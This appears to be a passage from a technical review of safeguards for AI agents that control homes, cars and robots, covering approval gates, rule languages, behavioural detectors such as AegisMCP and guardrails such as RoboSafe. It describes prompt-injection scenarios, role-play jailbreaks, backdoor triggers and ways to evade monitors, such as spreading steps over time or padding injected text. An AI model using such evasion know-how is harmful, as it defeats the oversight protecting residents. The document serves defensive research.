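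The gate issues a single-use approval for one exact motion. It checks the approval again immediately before the motion starts, and then every 10 milliseconds while the excavator moves. In 552 simulated attacks on the gate, a version that ran its full checks only when issuing the approval let 120 unauthorised motions start. The complete version let none start, and it accepted all 120 legitimate requests in a separate set.

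Checking during motion greatly reduced the amount of soil dumped into the closed site. With a gate that stopped checking once the motion had begun, the excavator dumped up to 1.23 cubic metres there. With continuous checks, it dumped nothing if the site closed before dumping began, and at most 0.33 cubic metres if the site closed during dumping. But the simulation paused the excavator while the software calculated how to stop it, typically for 142 milliseconds, whereas a real excavator would keep moving.

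Comparing states also requires some tolerance. In the loaded tests, the excavator's joints drifted slightly in all 52 delayed starts, so a gate that accepted only the exact approved position would have blocked all of them.

### Rules that read the current state

A signed mission covers one task. Many sensible restrictions apply to every task, and a designer can write them once as general rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, created a small language for this purpose. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response to enforce:

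```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Suppose someone tells a household robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The robot can find the mug, fill it and locate the laptop, but the rule applies just before it pours. A short function then checks whether the target is on a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. The laptop is not on the list, so the robot stops.

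A rule can also respond by asking the user, making the model reconsider, or carrying out a fixed action. Rules can respond to a change in the surroundings or the end of a task, as well as to a command, so they can catch some omissions. For example, when an agent reports that it has finished cooking, a rule could check the stove and turn it off.

In tests with a simulated household robot, the unprotected agent carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, at rates of up to 79 percent. With the rules, it carried out none, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 59 to 54 percent. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in question, so the results show that the rule language can express these hazards. They are weaker evidence of protection against hazards that the rule-writers hadn't read about. The robot's plan also identified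 the laptop by name, whereas a rule on a real robot would depend on a camera to recognise it.

Another kind of state check compares the model's stated reason with the facts. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design for cloud computing in which an agent submits each proposed operation with a justification and has no credentials to carry out the operation itself. The system first applies fixed policies to the true state, such as a ban on deleting an active production database, and then checks the justification against that state. If the agent wants to shut down a server because of high processor use, but the measured load is 15 percent, the system refuses.

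He and Yu tested this on 10,000 simulated operations, 2,500 of them unsafe. The policies stopped 93 percent of the unsafe ones and the consistency check stopped the remaining 7 percent, with a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. All 7,500 legitimate operations went ahead.

The idea would also apply to a home agent that tries to open a window and claims the bedroom is too hot when the thermometer shows 17 degrees. But He and Yu didn't test physical devices, and every unsafe operation that passed their policies happened to contain a contradiction. A harmful command with a true justification would pass the second check. For example, a burglar could inject an instruction to open the window on a day when the room really is hot.

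### Fixed rules in a car

Cars are a good test for rules that depend on state, because unlocking the doors is normal in a car park and dangerous on a motorway. A designer could give a language model the vehicle's state and ask it to decide what to do with a command. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models and 202 spoken commands. The models received the speaker's role, the state of the car and a written policy, and had to choose among seven decisions, including carrying out the command, refusing it, asking for confirmation and leaving it to the driver.

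The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, chose correctly in 89 percent of cases. The three strongest models each wrongly approved two or three of the 161 commands that should not have gone ahead immediately. This rate is low, and newer models may well do better, but a car receives many commands. Afroze and colleagues conclude that a separate mechanism must check permissions and vehicle state before the car carries out a command.

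Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, measured what such a mechanism adds. They used three existing sets of test tasks, for airline customer service, a medical-records assistant and an in-car assistant. *TRACE* (2026) describes the in-car set, CAR-bench, which gives the agent 58 connected tools and a simulated user. One CAR-bench rule requires the agent to list the details of certain actions and get the user's explicit consent before taking them.

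In every condition the agent had the full written policy in its prompt. The only difference was whether code also enforced the parts that code can check:

| Tasks and model | Runs with a violation, without enforcement | Task success, without enforcement | Task success, with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
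| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Enforcement reduced violations to zero in all four cases, which was guaranteed because the code rejects every call that breaks one of these rules. CAR-bench's own compliance score, which covers the whole policy and relies partly on a language model as judge, rose from 0.83 to 0.97. This score better indicates how much of the policy the code reached.

Task success improved, even though people often expect safety checks to get in the way. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with a clear reason lets the agent try again in a permitted way, whereas an unchecked mistake causes the task to fail. This explanation is plausible, but CAR-bench counts policy compliance as part of success, so some of the in-car gain follows automatically from preventing violations. The airline gains were too small to be statistically significant with either model.

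Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements in the three policies, or 74 percent. Nearly all of these needed only simple checks, such as comparing a parameter with a stored value. The other 33 requirements concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, or judgements such as whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation.

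### Permissions in a smart home

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez took a simpler approach in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (October 2026). They wanted an agent that could repair a smart home as well as operate it, so they connected the agent to a broader interface instead of Home Assistant's restricted one for language models, but they wrote each of its tools by hand. The agent used a temporary token that the user could revoke at any time, and it had no access to the operating system or network settings.

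When the researchers asked the agent for information from the restricted areas, it tried its available tools but could not get in. The trial was informal and used dummy devices and a few real ones, such as a smart light, but deliberately left out critical devices. It gives some evidence that the limits on system access work, but it does not show whether the same permissions would be enough for a lock or a heater. As with DCP's tokens, an injected command can use everything the token allows while the token is valid.

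The agents were much worse at recovering from faults than at everyday control. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested six models on 25 problems such as power failures, disagreeing sensors and lost network connections. They scored the commands with F1, a measure that falls when the agent omits necessary commands or adds unnecessary ones. The best score was 49 percent, compared with 90 percent on ordinary requests involving several devices. A designer should therefore be cautious about refusing a command halfway through a task and relying on the agent to recover.

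### Who writes the rules

All these systems need someone to decide what is allowed and write it down precisely. For example, Hong and colleagues left out ten enforceable rules for the medical assistant because writing them required medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

Language models can write some of the rules. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to write ten for the household robot. They report a precision of 96 percent and a recall of 71 percent, so the rules were usually right when they blocked something but missed over a quarter of the hazards. Elsewhere, the paper gives the 96 percent as the share of risky cases stopped, which is inconsistent with that recall. One generated rule did not classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. Another banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

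In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026) have a model translate a car's written policy into rules at the start of a conversation, which a program then applies. In their example, when the air conditioning comes on, the agent must close any window more than 20 percent open. If the driver's window is at 25 percent, the passenger's at 100 and the rear ones at 0 and 10, the program determines that the agent must close the front two. It also predicts the effect of the agent's commands, so it would detect a plan that turns on the air conditioning and opens the windows in the same step.

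On CAR-bench, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner, single attempts succeeded 67 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the organisers' baseline. Each turn took 19.2 seconds, compared with 3.2 for the baseline, and each attempt used more than four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). Bouchekir and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to parts of the policy for which the program had no executable rule.

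The designs treat unforeseen cases differently. AuthGuard-R rejects anything the mission does not include, so a robot that meets an unexpected closed door may have to wait for a person. AgentSpec allows anything that no rule forbids. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tested AgentSpec with three default rules, against deleting files, uploading data and opening system files. The test used recordings of agents that had failed in ways these rules were not written to catch, such as quietly changing their own goal.

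Neither design would catch the towel over the bedroom heater. The resident asked for 21 degrees, so the command belongs to the approved task. A rule about towels would help only if someone had written one and the system could detect the towel.

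## Behavioural detectors that watch sequences of commands

An agent with the right permissions can silence the siren and then unlock the front door without failing a structural check. A state rule stops the unlock command only if someone anticipated that combination. Behavioural detectors are meant to catch such combinations without a separate rule for each. They learn what normal activity looks like, score how far recent commands depart from it, and raise an alert when the score is high.

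Older intrusion detectors for homes mostly look for unusual activity in network traffic, meaning the addresses, sizes and timing of messages. They work well when an attack changes the traffic, for example when a hijacked camera floods a website with requests. But an unlock command looks much the same on the network whoever asked for it. Zhan and colleagues therefore designed AegisMCP (October 2025) to record events at the protocol through which the agent calls its tools. A single unlock command looks ordinary there too, but the record also shows what else the agent did in the same session.

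### From tool calls to a graph

AegisMCP puts a proxy (a program that relays messages) between the agent and its MCP servers. The proxy records each tool call and each installation of a new server, which gives the agent new tools. A second program records the destination, port and number of bytes of each outgoing connection. By default, neither keeps the content of the messages. This protects the residents' privacy and reduces the work, but the record then shows only that the agent called the thermostat, not what temperature it set.

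Every ten seconds, AegisMCP turns the new events into a graph. The nodes include agents, MCP servers, tools, devices, files and outside addresses. The edges are the events that connect them, such as an agent calling a tool or a tool sending data to an address. The software then computes five scores for each new edge.

The session score describes the chain of calls that the edge belongs to. It depends on the chain's length, its branches, how rare the path is, and how soon the calls followed an installation or a change of permissions.

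Novelty is a yes-or-no rule. For a connection *u*, such as "this agent calls the unlock tool", at time *t*:

```
novelty(u) = 1  if  t − t_last(u) > Δ,  otherwise 0
```

Here t_last(*u*) is the last time the same connection occurred, and Δ is an adjustable waiting period. If the agent last unlocked the door a month ago and Δ is a week, the connection counts as new again.

The behaviour score comes from GraphSAGE, a neural network for graphs. Each node starts with a list of numbers that represents its type. In each of three rounds, the network averages the numbers of a node's neighbours and combines the result with the node's own, so the final numbers reflect connections up to three steps away. A small final network takes the numbers of the two nodes an edge connects and outputs a value between 0 and 1. Zhan and colleagues first trained the network to predict hidden edges in harmless activity,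 then trained it on a small set of labelled attacks.

The two remaining scores cover attributes, such as the number of bytes and the destination, and structure, meaning the number of connections at each end of the edge. AegisMCP combines all five in a weighted sum:

```
total = w1·behaviour + w2·session + w3·novelty + w4·attributes + w5·structure
```

The researchers tuned the weights on a separate set of sessions while capping false alarms per hour. They could also add the score of a filter that reads prompts to the total. A total above a lower threshold sets the alert level to "observe", and one above a higher threshold sets it to "high". A few patterns, such as a door unlocked at night, raise the alert directly.

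### One session scored by hand

Suppose the agent reads an email at 3 a.m., silences the siren and unlocks the front door. On another day, the resident has the agent silence the siren at 6 p.m. because of smoke from the cooker, and then asks it to let in a guest. The weights and scores below are illustrative, not AegisMCP's own, and apply to the unlock call in each session:

| Score | Weight | Night session | Evening session |
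|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Session | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Novelty | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| Attributes | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Structure | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | | **0.735** | **0.27** |

With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the night session triggers a "high" alert and the evening session triggers none. But if a resident who works late had used the agent to unlock the door the night before, the novelty score would be 0 and the total would fall to 0.535, which is only enough for "observe".

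Zhan and colleagues do not list the time of day among the features for the five scores. It matters mainly through the direct rule about unlocking at night, which somebody had to write by hand, as in AgentSpec.

### The test and its measures

Zhan and colleagues ran AegisMCP on a small home computer connected to 19 emulated devices, including locks, lights and a thermostat, and one real camera with a built-in siren. They generated 24 to 48 hours of household activity, with tens of thousands of sessions, and made about 10 percent of the sessions attacks. They compared AegisMCP with a detector that used only network traffic, a sequence model that read the order of tool names, and two other graph networks:

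| Detector | AUROC | Average precision | Recall at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AegisMCP | 0.985 | 0.947 | 55.7% |
| Network traffic only | 0.975 | 0.913 | 12.7% |
| Sequence model | 0.944 | 0.874 | 22.8% |
| Graph network with relation types | 0.828 | 0.723 | 32.9% |
| Plain graph network | 0.735 | 0.509 | 0% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. To calculate average precision, one ranks the sessions from highest to lowest score, finds the share of attacks among the sessions up to and including each attack, and averages these shares.

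Recall at a 2 percent false-positive rate is the measure closest to practical use. The researchers set the alert threshold on separate data so that at most 2 percent of harmless sessions would trigger an alert, then counted how many attacks in the test triggered one. At this threshold, AegisMCP missed 44 percent of the attacks.

The traffic detector was almost as good as AegisMCP on the first two measures. It did much worse only at the strict threshold, where it caught about one attack in eight. This suggests that both detectors could separate most attacks from most harmless sessions, but that the traffic detector gave a few harmless sessions very high scores.

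The researchers also removed parts of AegisMCP and retrained it, but reported most of the effects without numbers. Without the initial training on harmless activity, average precision fell by more than 20 percentage points, which would put it well below the traffic detector. Without the session features, more of the alerts were false, particularly when the detector was recognising chains of data theft. Without the novelty rule, AegisMCP missed more first contacts with new servers and addresses.

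It is less clear how much the graph network contributes. The results table lists the winning detector as "Lite GraphSage", but elsewhere in the paper "Lite" can mean a random forest (a simpler, older method) that uses 19 hand-picked features. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared the two approaches on a different set of MCP sessions. Ensembles of decision trees, which include random forests, reached an AUROC of about 0.975, and the best graph network reached 0.917.

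### Theft of data, not burglary

AegisMCP's detection figures cover two groups of attacks, neither of which involves a hazardous physical action. In one, the agent read a configuration file, summarised it and sent the summary to an outside address. In the other, it installed a malicious MCP server and then used that server's tools. Zhan and colleagues also ran scenarios in which the agent unlocked a door at night, streamed from the camera unnoticed or suppressed an alarm, but reported no detection rates for these.

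The attacks used to score AegisMCP leave conspicuous traces, either data sent to an address the home has never contacted or a new server that appears shortly before the suspicious calls. Silencing a siren and unlocking a door requires neither, so AegisMCP's recall for that sequence could be much lower than 55.7 percent.

Another problem is that the researchers labelled attack sessions mainly with simple rules and checked a sample by hand. One rule flagged a call to a new provider after an installation, and another flagged an unusual destination after access to sensitive data. AegisMCP's features include closeness to an installation and how new the destination is, so part of its high score may only show that it learned to reproduce the labelling rules. An attack that the rules missed would also count as a false alarm if AegisMCP caught it.

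*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes a more recent design that also focuses on data. A hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved stages from observed events, would assign each tool call to one of six stages of an attack, from exploring the available tools to sending data out. Five rules would then flag suspicious progress, such as an agent reading sensitive data and sending it to the network within five calls.

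The final stage in ChainWatch's scheme is data theft, so the scheme poorly fits a burglary that ends with an unlocked door. ChainWatch is also untested: Narayan and colleagues traced five attack scenarios through the design on paper, because they found no benchmark with labelled chains of harmless-looking calls. They also report that they found no MCP defence against such chains published up to April 2026, although AegisMCP targets them.

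### How rare attacks turn most alerts into false ones

A tenth of the sessions in AegisMCP's test were attacks, and the share of correct alerts depends heavily on this number. If *p* is the share of attacks, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then:

```
share of alerts that are correct = p·R / (p·R + (1 − p)·F)
```

A smaller share of a detector's alerts are correct when attacks are rare. Among 10,000 sessions with 1,000 attacks, a detector with a recall of 55.7 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent would catch 557 attacks and flag 180 harmless sessions, so 76 percent of its alerts would be correct. Among 100,000 sessions with 100 attacks, it would catch about 56 attacks and flag 1,998 harmless sessions, so only about 3 percent of its alerts would be correct.

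Even one attack per 1,000 sessions is probably far too high a rate for a home. A household with 50 agent sessions a day would suffer an attack every 20 days. It would also get about one false alarm a day, and most people would presumably soon ignore the alerts or switch them off.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, and researchers have been slow to absorb it. Erbacher (2022) complains in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that there is still no clear understanding of how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

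AegisMCP may do better than this calculation suggests, because its reported false alarms don't fit a rate of 2 percent. If the generated activity contained 20,000 sessions, 18,000 of them harmless, and a fifth went into the test, a 2 percent rate would produce 72 false alarms in 3,600 harmless sessions. But the paper reports 0.072 false alarms an hour, which would be two over about 28 hours. The sequence model's rate of 0.036 an hour would be one over the same period.

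Most likely, 2 percent was only the upper limit on the false-positive rate when the researchers set the threshold, and far fewer harmless sessions exceeded the threshold in the test. The reported average precision of 0.947 supports this. With 10 percent attacks and a recall of 55.7 percent, a true false-positive rate of 2 percent would have limited average precision to about 0.92.

Two false alarms in 3,600 sessions would be a rate of 0.06 percent, but two alarms are too few to establish a rate that low. If the rate held, the detector would be very useful, because about half its alerts would be correct even with only one attack in 1,000 sessions. The hourly figure also can't be applied directly to a real home, because the simulated household ran hundreds of agent sessions an hour.

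Research in this area often tests detectors at unrealistic attack rates. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test samples, and that no evaluation varied this share. The researchers then trained several detectors on a large set of synthetic agent sessions. One had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879, but if 2 percent of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about twelve false alerts for every correct one.

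The result also depended on which harmless sessions the test included. At the same attack rate, 11.7 percent of this detector's alerts would be correct if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but 3.9 percent if they were all "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks. A home where residents often silence the siren and open the door for guests would be closer to the second case.

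The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds to it. *CURA* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that operate ordinary computer programs. Its alarm threshold is set using only successful runs, with a statistical guarantee on the false-alarm rate, and an alarm brings in a stronger model to help. This rescued 23 of 70 failing runs, and the stronger model was needed on only 38 runs. A home system could similarly respond to an alert by running a second check or asking the resident, instead of locking everything down.

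A false alarm can interrupt a robot halfway through a movement. Liu and colleagues warn that overly conservative monitors can cause frequent false stops. They want evaluations to report how much safety a monitor adds, how often it intervenes and how often the robot recovers.

### What a detector can learn from tool names

AegisMCP does not use the content of tool calls, and Zavrak's experiments show how much this can weaken detection. Zavrak trained detectors on about 4,400 sessions in which agents did tasks such as managing calendars, alarms and files. A graph network that used only tool names, the length of the replies and a numerical code for the parameters reached an AUROC of 0.64. With the text of the parameters and replies, it reached 0.917.

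The attacks in that dataset mostly changed content rather than the order of the tools, which puts a detector like AegisMCP at a disadvantage in the comparison because it looks for unusual sequences. But many physical hazards also come from the content. Setting a heater to 25 degrees calls the same tool in the same order as setting it to 21, so the two commands look identical in a record without parameters.

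Reading the content only partly solves this. In one test run, the detector that read it caught 87 percent of the attacks that altered both the parameters and the replies, but 37 percent of those that altered only the parameters. A single changed value often falls within normal variation.

Zavrak also found that the way researchers divide their data can inflate the results. If sessions of the same task appear in both the training and test data, a detector can learn which tools belong to which task instead of how to recognise attacks. The detector without content had an AUROC of 0.898 when the data were divided at random, but 0.64 when the test contained only new tasks.

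Zhan and colleagues split their data by session, but they had generated the attacks from a few templates, so similar sessions probably appeared in both the training and test sets. They also tested AegisMCP on combinations of provider and tool that were missing from its training data, and found only a modest drop in average precision. This is encouraging for a home that adds a device, but the test didn't cover new types of attack or different households.

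Abbasi and colleagues tested both kinds of change. When they hid all the tool names, the detector that had flagged 19 percent of harmless sessions flagged 66 percent. They largely fixed a similar problem in a sequence model by hiding some tool names during training, so that it learned to handle unknown ones.

The detectors trained on the synthetic sessions did worse on recordings from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, where their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. Detectors trained on part of AgentDojo did much better on the rest, with AUROCs of up to 0.996, but the best of them had largely learned to recognise a few fixed phrases in the benchmark's attacks.

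The only tested detector that worked on both sets was a language model that judged whether each action served the user's request. It had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo without training on either set. This method is closer to a semantic guardrail than to a detector that learns what is normal. With an open model, about 90 percent of its alerts would still have been false at an attack rate of 2 percent.

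### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

A behavioural detector measures how far activity departs from a usual pattern, but many harmless events also depart from it, such as someone coming home from a late flight, a guest staying for a week or the household buying its first smart oven. Zhan and colleagues suggest adding familiar servers and addresses to an allowlist and setting maintenance periods for planned changes. This reduces false alarms, but every exception also lets an attacker do more without triggering the detector.

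The opposite error, missing a dangerous routine, is more serious. It happens because the training data show what people usually do, whether or not it is safe. If a family runs a heater beside a curtain every evening, the detector learns that this is normal. It may then raise an alert the first evening someone moves the heater to a safer place and operates it from another room.

A single ordinary command can also cause harm. Nassi and colleagues' calendar attack opened the windows without a long chain of calls, a new server or a strange address. A detector might flag opening a window after reading a calendar as unusual, but that sequence could look normal in a home where the agent often airs the rooms before guests arrive.

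The detector is also limited by which events it records and how it groups them. AegisMCP computes its session features within ten-second windows, so if the siren and the door are more than ten seconds apart, they fall into separate windows and the connection between them weakens. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could spread their steps over time, and propose examining several windows together. Processing events in ten-second batches also delays alerts, which would often arrive after the door has opened.

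Attackers can also imitate normal activity. Abbasi and colleagues found that some of their detectors relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned, which an attacker can partly control. When they lengthened the injected text, one detector's recall fell from 77 to 3 percent. They changed only the recordings and didn't test whether the longer injections would still mislead an agent, but the result shows how little the detector's score depended on the harmful action.

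Commands that don't go through MCP are missing from the record. Residents use wall switches and manufacturers' apps, and an attacker who has taken over one of those apps can send commands without the agent. Gaps in the record can also cause false alarms. If a resident unlocks the door by hand every day, the agent's first unlock command looks new even though the door is routinely unlocked at that hour.

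AegisMCP also cannot detect omissions, such as leaving a stove on, because an omission produces no tool call to score. A detector for this hazard needs regular readings of the devices' states and some idea of how long each state is acceptable.

### Detectors tested on physical hazards

Several studies from 2026 deal more directly with physical harm, but none measures how well a detector catches dangerous sequences of home commands from a hijacked agent.

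*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could find problems in records of a home's devices. Part of the benchmark is a set of 2,400 timed sequences, which average about 400 changes of state each. Half are normal, and the rest contain problems such as faulty devices, climate devices working against each other or safety hazards. The benchmark also covers omissions, such as a kitchen tap that nobody turned off. The researchers created the problems mainly by editing normal sequences, so each problem had a known cause.

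The results were poor. The best model on the sequences, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 score of 67.6 percent, but it flagged 78 percent of the normal sequences. Since half the sequences were normal, a program that flagged everything would have scored 66.7 percent. GPT-5 flagged 22 percent of the normal sequences, but it found only 49 percent of the problems.

The models also did poorly at identifying which devices caused the problem. Zou and colleagues compared the devices each model identified with the ones responsible, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The best average score on the sequences was 0.365. An alert that names the wrong device is of limited use to a resident deciding what to switch off.

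The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 score on a small subset of sequences by 7.5 percentage points, to about 71 percent. Even so, a home monitor needs a false-positive rate far below 22 percent.

For household robots, a monitor can use video instead of a list of commands. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 438 simulated or AI-generated videos of hazardous robot actions, with hazards chosen partly from hospital injury reports. Its monitor, HD-Guard, uses a small vision-language model to label each frame green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot, while a yellow label sends a short clip to a larger model to check.

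The benchmark gives full marks only for a warning that comes after the danger becomes visible and at least 200 milliseconds before the accident becomes unavoidable. This tests a monitor's usefulness much better than checking whether it eventually notices the danger. But every video contains a hazard, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a monitor would stop a robot when there is no hazard. When hazards are rare, that rate largely determines whether people keep the monitor switched on.

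Other robot monitors look for inconsistencies in the movement itself. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, which needs only recordings of successful runs and a description of the task. Sentinel checks whether the robot's successive plans for its next movements are consistent with each other, while a vision-language model assesses from video whether the task is progressing. It detected more than 97 percent of previously unknown failures in simulation and on real robots, but these were ordinary failures rather than attacks.

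*ActFovea* (2026) compares the camera image with the robot's movement. If the arm has moved but the image has not changed, the monitor holds the robot still. This check cannot be used on a resident's heater or lock, because neither has a body whose movement should change the view.

*TMT* (2026) addresses robot models that somebody has tampered with so that a particular sight triggers harmful behaviour. The researchers trained a second model to produce the same normal action whether or not the trigger was in view. In tests on a real robot, their detector caught every activation and raised no false alarms. This is a strong result, but the problem is narrow because the detector looks for a hidden trigger, not for danger in general.

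These monitors can catch a robot that moves erratically, acts on an outdated picture or responds to a planted trigger. They would probably miss the hospital robot that follows a notice to Station 103, because it drives smoothly and its camera pictures match its movements the whole way.

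## Semantic guardrails that judge an action in its setting

Semantic guardrails check for hazards in an action's setting, such as a fork left inside a microwave that an agent is about to start. A behavioural detector can establish that the agent often starts the microwave at seven in the evening, but not that there is a fork inside. Semantic guardrails rely on a guard model, a language or vision-language model that reads the proposed action together with the person's instruction, the scene and the most recent steps.

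Their two main targets are contextual hazards, such as the fork, and temporal hazards, such as a stove that nobody turns off.

In the simplest design, the guard model judges each step directly. In more elaborate designs, it writes tests or logical rules that ordinary software applies.

### Asking a model about every step

Several tests in this area use the household tasks from *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which has 750 tasks for a robot in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. Of these, 300 are detailed hazardous instructions, such as breaking a vase, and 300 are safe instructions of similar length for comparison. Another 100 describe a danger at four levels of vagueness. The last 50 are long tasks with a hazard that depends on timing. In one, the robot has to cook a potato and then water a plant, and it must turn the burner off within two steps of turning it on.

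Yin and colleagues tested nine agent designs with GPT-4 and no safety instructions. The most cautious design refused 10 percent of the detailed hazardous instructions, and most refused none. Some designs caused little harm only because they planned badly and failed at everything, so a low rate of harm can reflect incompetence.

Yin and colleagues then put a GPT-4 filter between the planner and the robot's controls. The filter, which later papers call ThinkSafe, checks each planned step and ends the task if one looks unsafe. It blocked some hazardous actions but also rejected many safe tasks, and it barely helped with long tasks.

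A guard that checks every step has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly stops a share *f* of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, then for a task of *n* steps:

```
share of safe tasks that survive = (1 − f)^n
```

In a later test, ThinkSafe cut the success rate on safe tasks from 96 to 24 percent, so about three quarters of the tasks that would otherwise have succeeded now failed. The tasks average about five steps, and by this formula, a guard that wrongly stopped 24 percent of harmless steps would produce that result.

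### How RoboSafe checks one command

That later test comes from *RoboSafe* (2025), which presents a more structured guard. Suppose the robot is about to turn on the microwave. The guard model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main tests, first lists the objects visible in the camera image, with their states and materials. The list might include a microwave that is closed and off, a ceramic bowl and a metal fork. The software adds the robot's own state, such as what it is holding.

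It then searches a memory of earlier cases. Each case contains a scene, an action, an explanation of why the action was risky or harmless, and a small test. A text encoder turns the current action and its context into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are to each stored case. The retrieval score is:

```
score = w · [0.6 · sim(action) + 0.4 · sim(context)]
```

The context consists of the scene, the instruction and the recent steps. The weight *w* is inversely proportional to how common the case's label is, because most cases in ordinary use are harmless and would otherwise crowd out the risky ones. In this illustration, the memory holds three harmless cases for every risky one, so a risky case gets three times the weight:

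| Stored case | Action similarity | Context similarity | Score before weighting | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave started with soup inside (harmless) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Toaster started with a knife in the slot (risky) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 2.04 |

The guard model receives the three highest-scoring cases as examples. As harmless cases accumulate, the weighting could make all three examples risky ones. This should help with rare hazards, but it might also make the model flag too many safe actions.

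With the examples in front of it, the model reasons about the current scene and writes one or more tests as short pieces of Python. For the microwave, a test could look like this:

```
action == "turn on microwave"
and any(item.material == "metal" for item in microwave.contents)
```

An ordinary Python interpreter runs the tests, and the guard blocks the action if any of them is true. A person can read the tests afterwards and see why the robot stopped. But the tests use only the list of objects, so if the model overlooked the fork, the guard lets the robot start the microwave.

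RoboSafe also adds new cases to its memory as it works. It keeps only those whose tests ran without an error, which filters out broken code but not wrong decisions. If the guard blocked an action with a ceramic bowl by mistake, that case could enter the memory and serve as an example the next time a bowl is involved.

### Tests that look back at earlier steps

For temporal hazards, the guard model reads the instruction at the start of the task and derives conditions on the order of actions. *RoboSafe* calls them temporal predicates and distinguishes three types:

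| Predicate | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | An earlier action must already have happened | Take the fork out before starting the microwave |
| Obligation | A follow-up must come within a set number of steps | Turn the stove off within two steps of turning it on |
| Adjacency | A follow-up must come immediately | Close the tap right after filling the cup |

Each predicate names a trigger, a response and a window, the number of steps allowed between them. The obligation for the stove could work like this:

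```
trigger  = "turn on stove"
response = "turn off stove"
window   = 2

before each action:
    if trigger has run and response has not run since:
        elapsed = current step − step of trigger
        if elapsed >= window and action != response:
            run response first, then resume the plan
```

In one of RoboSafe's demonstration tasks, a robot has to turn on the stove, pick up a knife and then slice an apple. When the robot proposes to slice the apple at step 3, the stove has been on for two steps, so the guard inserts "turn off stove" before allowing the slicing. If an action triggers a contextual test, the guard blocks it outright, but if a temporal predicate is triggered, the guard adds the missing step and returns the robot to its plan.

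This is a real advance over a guard that can only block actions, because some hazards require the robot to act. But the window is measured in steps rather than minutes, and a step might be picking up a knife or waiting half an hour for a stew. A burner that is turned off after two steps won't cook a potato. The checks also run before each action, and the paper describes no later check that would turn off the stove if turning it on was the robot's last action.

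### What the developers measured

The developers tested RoboSafe on SafeAgentBench with three agent designs, all running on GPT-4o. They compared it with ThinkSafe, AgentSpec's hand-written rules and two other guards. These are averages over the three agents:

| Guard | Hazardous plans executed | Safe tasks completed | Safe plans on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.11% | 96.22% | 10.00% |
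| AgentSpec | 66.22% | 91.22% | 9.33% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.56% | 24.11% | 6.00% |
| RoboSafe | 4.78% | 89.00% | 36.67% |

RoboSafe stopped slightly more hazardous plans than ThinkSafe and left far more safe tasks intact. AgentSpec interfered least but let most hazards through. In its developers' own test, AgentSpec had stopped every hazardous task, using rules written for those specific risks. Under a jailbreak that presented the instructions as role-play, agents with RoboSafe executed 5.22 percent of the hazardous plans, hardly more than without the attack.

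The loss on safe tasks is only seven points because these tasks are short. By the formula above, it corresponds to wrongly stopping about 1.5 percent of harmless steps. At that rate, a guardrail would stop more than half of the otherwise successful attempts at a 50-step task.

The hazardous tasks have a more basic problem. Yin and colleagues built them with explicit dangers, and the instructions usually state what is wrong, yet *RoboSafe* presents them as a test of contextual hazards. Two of the paper's examples are putting a fork into the microwave and turning it on, and pouring water on a laptop. A guard can recognise both dangers from the instruction alone. A test of context would ask the robot to heat soup in a microwave where someone had already left a fork.

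The guard's memory started with eight examples from SafeAgentBench, the benchmark used to test it, so it already contained tasks in the same style. The paper mentions separate training and test sets, but nearly all its rates on hazardous tasks match a whole number of tasks out of 300, the size of the full set, so it is unclear which tasks the developers kept for testing.

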